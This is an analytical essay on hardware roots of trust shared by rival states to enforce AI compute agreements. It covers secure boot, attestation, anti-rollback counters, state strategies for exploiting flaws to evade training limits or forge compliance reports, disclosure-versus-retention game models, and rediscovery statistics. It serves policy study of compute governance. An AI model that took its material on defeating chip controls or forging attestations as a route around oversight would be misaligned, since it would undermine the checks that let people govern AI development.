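# Secret flaws and blocked updates in hardware roots of trust shared by rival states

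## What a shared root of trust is and what a flaw in it allows

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that every later security check on the device relies on. It determines which firmware (the low-level software built into a device) may run, and it produces signed reports that show outsiders what the device is and what it is running. Phones, laptops and servers commonly contain one. Usually a single company, either the chip maker or the device maker, holds the keys used to approve new firmware.

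Some researchers have proposed checking or enforcing an international agreement on AI by adding a root of trust to AI chips and having rival states govern it together. Each state would hold a key, and the firmware could change only with signatures from several states. Joint governance creates a problem that ordinary devices rarely face. All the states would own chips of the same design, so a state that finds a flaw (a weakness that lets someone defeat a protection) in its own chips has also found it in its rivals' chips. The state can keep the flaw secret or report it, but if it reports the flaw, the repair still needs its rivals' signatures.

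### From power-on to attestation

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the documentation of an open-source root of trust, describes how a chip called Earl Grey starts. The chip first runs code from a read-only memory, or ROM, that the factory built into the silicon. Nobody can alter this code after manufacture, so its designers kept it as simple as they could. It does minimal setup, checks the next piece of code and then runs it.

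The check uses public-key cryptography. The company that sets up the chip at the factory keeps a private key and writes the matching public key into fuses, which are memory that can be written only once. The company signs each firmware release with the private key. At every start, the ROM computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. If it doesn't, the ROM tries a second stored copy of the firmware, and if that also fails, the chip does not start. Firmware that passes then checks the next stage in the same way, using keys that belong to the chip's current owner.

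Checking signatures does not stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware, because old firmware has valid signatures too. If version 6 repairs a flaw in version 5, an attacker could reinstall version 5 and use the flaw again. Roots of trust therefore include an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that only rises, and the device will not run firmware whose number is lower. OpenTitan firmware carries a marker for this comparison, and the chip's owner can raise the minimum version the chip accepts for the owner's part of the code.

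The remaining step is attestation, in which the device signs a statement of what it is and which firmware it runs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of another open-source root of trust, meant for data-centre chips, describes how this works. Each chip leaves the factory with its own random secret in its fuses. The chip derives an identity key from this secret, and the vendor has issued a certificate for that key. During start-up, the boot code mixes secret material with a hash of the next firmware stage, derives a new key from the mixture, and signs a certificate for the new key with the earlier one. That stage then does the same for the one after it. Different firmware gives a different hash and so different keys, so anyone who follows the certificates back to the vendor can tell that the chip is genuine and exactly which firmware it started.

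### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device of this kind for agreements between states, called a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). A "guarantee processor" sits between an AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations, and it could also destroy the AI chip.

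The processor could either verify compliance or enforce it. In a verification-only arrangement, the owner may run anything, and the processor only supplies proof on request. It could prove, for instance, that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. In an enforcement arrangement, the processor blocks whatever breaks the rules. It might halt a training run above a certain size unless the model has passed certain safety tests.

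Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that major states or blocs act as co-signers (they call them "approvers"). Whoever assembles the device would write the co-signers' public keys into it. In the simplest version, every co-signer must sign every update, and each firmware release expires after a few months. This would extend an existing practice, since Caliptra already requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware.

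Petrie and colleagues observe that major states are reluctant to restrict their own AI development without credible assurance that competitors will do the same. Inspections could supply that assurance, but they would also expose military and commercial secrets. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side complied would solve this problem, but it is very hard to find one whom all the major powers would trust with that access. A shared device with an open design that every party can audit is meant to take the inspector's place.

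The parties could avoid depending on one common processor, but the alternatives have drawbacks. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which gives the builder good reason to make them strong. They think this would probably not work for the guarantee processor, because the builder could leave itself a hidden way to restrict its rival's chips. Another option is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever their outputs differ. A bloc could then not escape the rules by exploiting a hidden weakness in just one processor. But this arrangement costs more, and it gives each bloc a component inside the other's machines that could halt them.

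Nobody has built a jointly governed root of trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions an early prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but this is far from a device that two hostile governments could rely on. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US plans for it include shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,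 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described their disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

### Three uses of a flaw

A state that finds a flaw in the shared device could use it to evade the agreed rules on its own chips, to spy on or disable a rival's chips, or to forge attestations.

Evasion is the easiest use of a flaw to picture. If the device blocks training runs above a certain size, a state that can use a flaw to switch off the block can train whatever it likes on hardware its rivals believe is under control. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government that assigns thousands of specialists to search for flaws. A flaw they found in the firmware might work on every AI chip the country owns. A physical attack is slower because technicians have to modify the chips one by one, and its reach depends on the success rate,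 the time each chip takes and the equipment available. These limits matter because evading restrictions at a useful scale could mean modifying thousands or even millions of chips.

Unlike ordinary hacking, evasion needs no access to the rival's systems. A government that knows of a flaw in a rival's telephone network still has to reach the network, get past its defenders and stay unnoticed. The rival can end the operation at any moment by installing an update or pulling a cable. A state that evades the rules works in its own buildings, among guards and engineers it employs, on chips it has bought. It can take as much time as it wants and has plenty of spare chips to ruin. It still faces the device itself, any inspections the agreement provides for, and foreign intelligence services.

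Commercial roots of trust are designed for a different attacker. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and CHIPS Alliance accepts that an attacker with physical access can trivially defeat the update and recovery functions. These choices are sensible for a cloud company protecting its own servers from outsiders. Under a treaty, however, the chip's owner has both physical access and a motive to attack, which is why flexHEG depends so heavily on its enclosure.

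A state could also use the same flaw in a more familiar way, to attack a rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) may take only one compromised device. They also consider sabotage. Chips might stop on a signal or at a set time, or might introduce small errors that slow a rival's research without being noticed, much as the Stuxnet malware interfered with Iran's uranium centrifuges. Petrie and colleagues try to block one route to sabotage by keeping the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. For any of these attacks, the attacker needs a way in, whether over a network, through an insider or in the supply chain, and a data centre that does secret work may have no outside connection.

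An attacker who can forge a device's reports can use them as false evidence. According to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker who obtains the secret in a chip's fuses can derive the chip's identity key, create certificates below it and impersonate the chip. Caliptra offers a partial remedy. When a new chip arrives, its owner can add fresh random data to the fuses, which gives the chip a new identity that the attacker cannot reproduce. This protects an honest owner from a thief, but it does not stop an owner who extracts the secret so that an ordinary computer can pose as a restricted chip and report that it is complying.

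The importance of forgery depends on the kind of agreement. In a verification-only arrangement, the device blocks nothing, so a state can break the rules without a flaw but needs one to keep producing reports that show compliance. In an enforcement arrangement, the state must first use the flaw to defeat the block, and can then forge reports to hide that it has done so.

A flaw may be a mistake, or one of the parties may have planted it. Petrie and Aarne warn that states under verification may also help to design the device, and could introduce weaknesses that look like ordinary engineering choices. Overseeing production catches only some flaws. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and comparing them closely with the published design. If there are *n* altered chips and inspectors sample each chip with probability *p*, the chance of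 sampling at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a thousand altered chips and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that is about 63%. The comparison can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every chip will match the design. Only someone who studies or tests the design can find such a flaw, and that person may work for a government that wants to keep it secret and exploit it.

### Flaws that an update can and cannot fix

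Installing new firmware fixes some flaws. One example is CVE-2024-56161 (its identifier in a public catalogue of flaws), which Petrie and Aarne cite among the weaknesses found in processors' protected environments. Google researchers found that certain AMD processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode, the updatable instructions that control a processor's inner workings. Someone with administrator rights on a server could load microcode that AMD had never approved and so undermine the protection of customers' data on that machine. Google told AMD privately in September 2024, AMD supplied a fix to its customers in December, and the flaw became public in February 2025. For some machines, AMD also updated the firmware behind attestation so that customers could check whether a server had the fix.

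Other flaws are in parts that cannot be updated. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone model from the 4S to the X. Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold, though later models had chips without the flaw. Using checkm8 required a cable connection to each phone, which limited what an attacker could do with it. The owner of a data centre, however, has that kind of physical access to every machine there.

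The fuses can cause a similar problem. OpenTitan has room for several signing keys, so the maker can mark a stolen key as invalid in the chips it produces from then on, but this doesn't protect chips that left the factory before anyone knew of the theft. Firmware can't repair physical defences either. If someone learns to open the enclosure without setting off the sensors, new code may make the attack harder but cannot change the enclosure. An agreement might also make some firmware unpatchable on purpose. Petrie and Aarne discuss giving each device a minimal fallback mode that nobody can revoke, to guard against abuse by the co-signers, and they acknowledge that a flaw in that mode would remain unless the chips' users agreed to a fix.

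The lasting remedy for flaws of this sort is new hardware, which takes years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated how long flexHEG would take to spread if chip makers built it directly into their products. They estimated one to four years for the change to reach all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stopped being useful for frontier AI development. Replacing a flawed root of trust might go faster if the parties treated it as an emergency, but they would be starting from a similar timetable. In the meantime, they would have to rely on inspections or stop trusting attestations from the affected chips.

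Whether a flaw can be patched also determines whether attestation can recover from it. In Caliptra, each stage of the firmware receives keys that depend on its own hash, and the stage below does not pass on the secrets it used to make them. An attacker who breaks into the top stage can therefore forge reports only for the flawed version. Once the other parties require reports from the repaired version, the attacker has to install it or stop reporting, and the anti-rollback counter prevents a return to the old one. Recovery fails if the flaw exposes the secret in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance says that the identity key made from that secret is not renewable, and whoever has the secret can compute the right keys for any future firmware, including the repaired version.

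## When a state gains by keeping a flaw secret

A state that finds a flaw in the shared device can retain it, keeping it secret for its own use, or disclose it, reporting it so that the parties can fix it. Governments already make this choice about ordinary software. Joint governance makes disclosure less attractive, because a fix may take longer when rivals have to sign it. But it also makes secrecy more dangerous, because a state cannot fix its own chips without telling its rivals.

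### A one-year model

A small model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a state has just found a flaw and is thinking about the coming year. The model uses five quantities:

- *v* is the value to the state of using the flaw in secret for the year.
- *L* is the loss to the state if a rival exploits the flaw for the year.
- *q* is the chance that the rival has the flaw too.
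- *w* is the exposure window, in years: the time between the rival learning of the flaw and the fix running on the state's own devices.
- *e* is the chance that a rival who hears of the flaw through disclosure exploits it during that window.

A state that retains the flaw gains *v* but risks losing *L* with probability *q*, so on average it gets *v* − *qL*. A state that discloses gives up *v*, and the rival may exploit the flaw until the fix arrives, so on average it gets −*weL*. Retaining is better when *v* − *qL* is greater than −*weL*, which rearranges to

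*q* < *v*/*L* + *we*.

With *v* = 10 and *L* = 40, the right-hand side is 0.25 if the fix is instant, so the state keeps the secret whenever it puts the rival's chance of having the flaw below one in four. If the fix takes three months and the rival is certain to exploit the flaw in the meantime, the threshold doubles to 0.5.

| Time until the fix is running | Threshold for *q* if the rival is certain to exploit (*e* = 1) | Threshold if the rival exploits half the time (*e* = 0.5) |
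|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 months | 1.00 | 0.63 |

If the window lasts nine months and the rival is certain to exploit the flaw, the state does better by staying silent, even if it is almost sure that the rival already knows about it. Slow joint signing therefore encourages secrecy, even among states that would disclose a flaw if the fix were quick.

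The ratio of *v* to *L* matters as much as the delay. In a pure contest between equals, one side's gain is the other's loss, so *v* equals *L* and the threshold is 1 even with an instant fix. Disclosure becomes attractive only if the state fears the rival's use of the flaw more than it values its own. It might if it owns more of the affected chips, or if it thinks that unrestricted AI development by either side would endanger both. A government that signed the agreement because of that shared danger would have a relatively high *L*.

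A rival that already had the flaw would probably keep using it until the fix arrived, whatever the value of *e*. The model leaves this out, so it slightly underestimates the harm from disclosure when *e* is below 1. It also leaves out that the disclosing state could use the flaw itself during the window, which adds *wv* to that state's payoff and lowers the three-month threshold from 0.5 to about 0.44.

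### Why a state cannot quietly repair its own chips

With ordinary software, a government that finds a flaw would ideally patch its own computers in secret and leave its rival's vulnerable, gaining *v* without the risk that the rival uses the same flaw against it. It can't do this with a firmware flaw in a jointly governed root of trust, because a rival asked to sign the update would want to see what had changed. A state that keeps such a flaw secret therefore has to leave its own chips vulnerable too.

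The state can still take precautions outside the root of trust. It can reduce the number of people with administrator rights, which an attacker needed to exploit the AMD microcode flaw. It can also disconnect machines from the network and watch more closely for odd behaviour. These steps can be expensive. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working at an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 while its staff patched the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm exploited. A data centre that already had no outside connection would lose much less.

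These precautions help against a rival who wants to spy on the state's chips or sabotage them. Neither they nor a secret patch would stop a rival from using the flaw to evade the rules in its own buildings. Suppose spying and sabotage account for 15 of the loss of 40, and the rival's evasion for the other 25. Precautions that prevent four-fifths of the spying and sabotage cut the total loss to 28. With an instant fix, the threshold then rises from 0.25 to 0.36. A perfect secret patch would have raised it to 0.40, so the precautions recover most of the advantage that joint signing takes away.

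If the flaw were useful only for spying and sabotage, the same precautions would reduce the loss from 40 to 8. That is less than the 10 the state gains from using the flaw, so the state would keep it secret even if it knew that the rival had it too. Joint signing therefore strongly discourages secrecy only when outside precautions are weak or when the state mainly fears evasion by its rival.

A state's precautions against the flaw might also give the secret away. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), Moore, Friedman and Procaccia expected that if a government arranged secret patches with a software maker, its adversaries would become suspicious. Inspectors visiting a data centre under an agreement might likewise wonder why its operator had suddenly disconnected thousands of machines.

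### When a flaw makes breaking the agreement worthwhile

A state gains most from secretly using a flaw when the flaw could decide an AI race. Aarne and Petrie analyse this case with a two-player game in which each state either keeps to a flexHEG agreement or secretly breaks it. Once one state detects the other breaking it, the agreement collapses and both race without restrictions.

They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and measure everything else against it. *U(W)* is the value of winning the race. *P(doom)* is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI systems or a destructive war. *P(W|D)* is the probability that the state which breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is stable as long as the expected value of breaking the agreement is below 1:

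*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set *U(W)* to 1.5 and *P(doom)* to 0.1. The 1.5 is a compromise between two cases. They think winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued each extra piece of territory and wealth as much as the last, and about 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they have. For *P(doom)*, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

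With these values, cooperation is stable as long as *P(W|D)* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect a working agreement to meet this condition. If the rival notices a violation quickly and responds, the state that broke the agreement first has little better than an even chance of winning.

A good enough flaw can change that. If it raises *P(W|D)* to 0.9, the expected value of breaking the agreement is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, which is more than the value of cooperating. Aarne and Petrie see the greatest danger in agreements where the device enforces the rules, because the rival's chips would still be restricted after the violator had freed its own. They worry especially about firmware flaws, because the violator could free many chips before its rival reacted. Under a verification-only agreement, the device doesn't restrict the rival's chips, so the rival can start racing as soon as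 it notices the violation. But a flaw that lets the violator forge attestations could delay detection.

The 0.74 limit is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 0.56, though a *P(doom)* of one-third would bring it back up to 0.75.

If the race is dangerous enough, no flaw makes breaking the agreement worthwhile. Because *P(W|D)* cannot be more than 1, cooperation is stable for any value of *P(W|D)* when *U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) is below 1, which means *P(doom)* > 1 − 1/*U(W)*. Aarne and Petrie print this condition as *P(doom)* > 1/*U(W)*, which does not follow from their inequality. When *U(W)* is 1.5, the printed cut-off is 0.67 instead of 0.33, which makes agreements look more fragile than they are. The two versions agree when *U(W)* is 2, but above that the printed one makes agreements look more stable than they are. When *U(W)* is 4, for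 example, it gives a cut-off of 0.25 instead of 0.75.

Even the correct condition probably overstates how safe such an agreement would be. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state certain of winning could use part of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would lower *P(doom)* and make breaking the agreement attractive again. They add that states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Counting both losing and destruction as 0 can therefore make breaking the agreement look worse than it would to a real government.

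Their game leaves out the possibility that the rival also knows the flaw. Suppose the first violator's chance of winning is 0.9 if the rival does not know the flaw and 0.5 if it does. If the rival knows it with probability *q*, the violator's overall chance is 0.9 − 0.4*q*, which drops below 0.74 once *q* is more than about 0.4. A state that expects its rival to know the flaw then has no reason to move first.

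A state might still keep the flaw secret as insurance in case its rival breaks the agreement. Aarne and Petrie treat breaking the agreement as a yes-or-no choice, but note that real behaviour would range from private research on defeating the device to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Keeping a flaw without using it falls somewhere in that range. A rival that found out would have trouble telling whether the state was keeping the flaw as insurance or preparing to cheat.

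### Games in which both states choose

The one-year model fixes the rival's behaviour, whereas Moore and colleagues let both states choose. In their first game, either of two states may find a flaw in software they both rely on. The finder can stockpile the flaw or disclose it, without knowing whether the other state already has it. If it discloses, the maker fixes the flaw at once and both states get 0. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. Each state also bears a social cost δ, between 0 and 1, while the flaw stays open to criminals and other attackers.

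The two states never settle on both disclosing, except in the extreme case where δ equals 1. Suppose a state knows that its rival always discloses. If it finds a flaw that nobody has reported, it can infer that the rival hasn't found it yet. If it stockpiles the flaw, the worst that can happen is that the rival finds it later and has it fixed for everyone. Stockpiling is therefore the better choice, and the same is true for the rival.

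The incentive to stockpile flaws depends on *r*, the chance of rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds in secret. In the game between two equally skilled states, both stockpile if δ is at most (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). That limit is 0.82 when *r* is 0.1, 0.33 when *r* is 0.5, and 0.05 when *r* is 0.9. Above the limit, at least one state discloses. When the states differ in skill, the weaker one gives up stockpiling first because it is less likely to be the sole holder of a flaw. Moore and colleagues conclude that disclosure is least likely between states of similar ability, which is a problem for an agreement between the leading AI powers.

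In the second game, the states attack with the flaws they find, and if both have the same flaw, the faster one wins. The states never both disclose in this game, whatever the values.

Both games assume that a state which repairs its own systems can no longer use the flaw against its rival. Moore and colleagues defend this assumption for commercial software by arguing that the maker normally releases a patch to everybody. The assumption fits a jointly governed root of trust even better, because the signing rule enforces the same thing. The games also assume that fixes are instant, which fits much worse and which Moore and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. In the one-year model, adding a delay makes secrecy more attractive, so a more realistic version of their games would probably favor secrecy even more.

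*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a game with many rounds in which patching takes time. An attacked state may capture the attack and use it against others, and a state that receives a patch may learn from it how to exploit the flaw. These additions produced two results that Moore and colleagues had not found. In one example, the best plan for a state that patched quickly was to disclose the flaw, patch its own machines and then attack the rival's remaining unpatched machines two rounds later.

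In another example, both states disclosed flaws and neither attacked. One state was much better at finding flaws, but it could gain only 2 per round by attacking and would lose 20 if the rival attacked. The rival also had a 90% chance of capturing an attack and reusing it. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to reuse attacks, both states attacked. When they instead halved the rival's patching speed, the more skilled state attacked. They concluded that peace required both fast patching and the ability to reuse captured attacks.

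With a shared root of trust, a rival would probably have no attack to capture, because a state that evades the rules on its own chips sends nothing to its rival. Patching would probably not be fast either, because it depends on rivals signing the update promptly. A state would also find it harder to disclose a flaw and then attack, because it cannot patch before its rivals have seen the update, although it might install the update faster than they do.

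No one has tested these games against how governments behave. Bao and colleagues applied theirs to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They calculated that the third-placed team could have raised its score from 254,452 to 268,543 and finished second. This suggests that the game can at least partly model contests with clear scores and rounds, but a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to guess most of the values the game needs.

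### "Nobody but us"

Intelligence agencies have often assumed that *q* is small. The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a flaw that it believes only the United States can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that still takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no rival has the supercomputers, leaving the weakness in place seems to carry little risk.

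This reasoning is weak for a device that governs AI chips. The parties to such an agreement are states with skilled intelligence services and enormous computing power. Each owns thousands of copies of the device and can take them apart.

The reasoning works better for a planted flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Whoever chose the standard's constants could have kept a related secret number and used it to predict the output. Other cryptographers could see that such a number might exist but had no practical way to calculate it. For such a flaw, *q* could be close to 0 even if the rival had studied the design thoroughly, unless a spy stole the number.

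### How often a second party finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and reached quite different figures. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presented work by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND obtained a private research group's records from 2002 to 2016, which covered 207 exploits and the zero-day flaws behind them. A zero-day is an exploitable flaw that is not public and that the product's maker does not know of. RAND treated these exploits as a stand-in for a government's arsenal.

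RAND divided those years into intervals and calculated the share of the flaws held by the group that had become public through someone else's discovery by the end of each interval. The median was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. A flaw and its exploit stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

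*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records of serious flaws in four pieces of software. It counted a rediscovery when two independent parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
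| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted to two mistakes in the version they had published that July. For the revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and removed those in which Google's automatic testing system or one person had reported the same flaw twice. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

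The studies reached different results partly because they counted different things. RAND recorded a match only when a flaw from the secret collection became public, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties reported the same flaw, even if one was the software's own maker. RAND's flaws also came from a group that develops exploits, while the public records include serious bugs that may be impossible to exploit. People who look for bugs to earn rewards may also often search in the same places.

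Both methods probably miss some rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could only see duplicates reported before then. Records were also incomplete. For example, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

Neither study measured *q*, the overlap between the secret collections of two rival states. Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Herr and colleagues found one small piece of evidence in a leak of NSA tools. Someone else had already discovered and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20%. They warned against relying on this figure because nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five flaws were.

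Taken at face value, all these rates favour secrecy in the one-year model. Even Android's 21.9% is below the 25% threshold that applies when the fix is instant. At the overall rate of 12.7%, a state would disclose the flaw only if its loss from the rival's use would be about eight times its gain from its own use. At RAND's yearly rate, the loss would have to be more than 17 times the gain.

But a yearly rate understates *q* for a device already in use for some time, because the rival may have found the flaw in an earlier year. If a rival has a 5.7% chance of finding a particular flaw each year, it has about a 25% chance of finding it within five years.

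### EternalBlue and the risk of theft

A rival can also learn of a flaw by stealing an exploit for it. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network, and the agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. Many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when ransomware called WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world.

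The NSA's estimate of how hard the flaw was to find did not matter once somebody had taken the exploit. In the one-year model, theft adds to *q*. If the chance of rediscovery is 12.7% and the chance of a leak is 15%, the chance of at least one is about 26%, just above the 0.25 threshold. Theft would be a particular danger with a flaw that defeats restrictions on AI chips, because a government would have to share it with many engineers and operators to use it on thousands of machines.

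After EternalBlue leaked, its victims could at least protect themselves with a patch that Microsoft had written and signed on its own. If a state's secret flaw in a jointly governed device leaked, the state would have to ask its rivals to sign the repair. It might not even learn of the theft, because a rival that stole a way to evade the rules would use it quietly, unlike the attackers behind WannaCry, who locked people's files and demanded money.

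### What AI has changed

The rediscovery studies cover a period when people, helped by automated testing tools, did most of the searching. AI models now do much of this work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has measurably changed the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws found. In early 2026, according to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went through about 6,000 files of Firefox's code in two weeks and produced 112 separate bug reports. Firefox had already been through decades of security review.

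If several groups give similar models the same code, they may well find the same flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote to a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting identical flaws, even before the first report was public. Another member of the list had argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already known. In May, Bagnall (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* with figures from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, which suggest that perhaps a third of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

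Not everyone on the list agreed. One contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), who used AI to look for flaws, had reported about a dozen to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. These are impressions from individual developers, and nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with data from 2026. If a rate of one-third applied to rival states, disclosure would be the better choice in the one-year model with an instant fix, but secrecy would still be better with a three-month window, where the threshold is 0.5.

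A rival must be able to exploit a flaw as well as find it. CyberScoop reported in May 2026 that older models could spot many of the bugs found by Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, but often could not turn them into working attacks. A state with a better model than its rival might therefore have a "nobody but us" advantage for a while.

Such an advantage may not last long. Melissa Hathaway writes that AI tools for finding flaws are emerging in both the United States and China, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Exploits have also become cheap. Healey cites a test in which an early version of Mythos took already public flaws and wrote eight different exploits within hours, for well under $20,000.

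In the longer run, though, AI could make rediscovery less likely. Healey compares the present wave of discoveries to a forest fire that clears away old, badly written software, after which a healthier ecosystem could grow. If defenders use AI to find and fix every flaw that the available models can detect, the remaining flaws will be ones that a rival's model is also likely to miss.

### A small device that many people have checked

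A root of trust has far less code than a web browser, and under an international agreement experts from every party would study it before anyone relied on it. Little of the evidence on rediscovery comes from similar systems. OpenSSL, a security library that experts study closely, had the lowest rediscovery rate in the 2017 data, but that rate is based on only two duplicates and incomplete records. Herr and colleagues also mention a simulation that gave a rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for "hardened" software, though its creators had not published their method.

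One case in the same data supports the opposite conclusion. Android phones with Qualcomm chips have a protected area for sensitive code, which is closer to a root of trust than anything else in the study. Independent researcher Gal Beniamini found a flaw that let an attacker run code in this area, and Qualcomm's staff found the same flaw separately.

The chance that a rival finds the same flaw depends on how thoroughly it searches and how hard the flaw is to find. A device's small size does not by itself raise or lower that chance. Suppose half of a device's flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each state has a 0.8 probability of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.1 probability of finding any given hard one. Most of the flaws a state finds will be easy ones, which the rival has probably found too, so the chance that the rival has a given flaw from the state's collection is 72%.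 If reviewers remove all the easy flaws before the device goes into use, that chance falls to 10%.

Careful review therefore leaves fewer flaws, but each one is more tempting to keep secret. According to Penligent, a security company, a review of the file-transfer program curl with Mythos reported five "confirmed" flaws, but the program's maintainers accepted only one and rated it low in severity. A state that found a serious flaw in code of that quality could reasonably suppose that no one else knew of it.

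Scarcity is also a reason to disclose. Ablon notes that if software is full of flaws, fixing one gives only modest protection, because an attacker can turn to another. If a root of trust has only a few serious flaws, fixing one might take away the rival's only way in. In the one-year model this means a higher *L*, which lowers the threshold for keeping a secret. A state would have to weigh this against the lower *q* without knowing either number with any confidence.

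A state's estimate of *q* could also suddenly go out of date. All the parties would have the device's published design, and each could examine it again whenever a stronger AI model appeared. Several rivals might then find, in the same week, a flaw that none of them could find before. A state that had kept the flaw secret for years would have little time to report it before its rivals could use it.

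## How national disclosure rules would treat such a flaw

The one-year model treated a state as a single decision-maker. In a real government, the people who find a flaw, the people who want to exploit it and the people who have to defend against it often work for different agencies. The United States and the United Kingdom have published procedures for settling disputes between these agencies. Specialists call these equities processes, because each agency has an interest, or "equity", in what happens to the flaw. China and the European Union have instead published rules for companies and researchers. These rules affect how soon a government hears about flaws that others find.

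Many governments may have no disclosure procedure. RAND's commentary *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017), published when the American procedure came out, warned that several countries were probably finding, keeping and exploiting zero-days without a proper way to weigh the trade-offs.

### An imagined flaw under the US charter

The US government has had an equities process since 2010 and published a charter for it in November 2017. In a statement on the charter, the White House described a tension between publicising every flaw the government discovers and keeping a few for use against very capable adversaries. The charter's default is disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

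An NSA analyst studying the guarantee processor might find that an oddly formatted update file makes the processor skip part of its signature check. Anyone who owns a chip could use such a file to load their own firmware and remove the limit on training runs. New firmware could fix the flaw. Because the flaw is new and unpublished, it would qualify for review. The NSA would submit a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain it.

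The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA also runs. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies on the Equities Review Board, which include the State, Treasury, Justice, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the CIA. An agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree with the recommendation or object. If one objects, the agencies hold talks within seven business days. If the talks fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that disagrees can appeal through the National Security Council.

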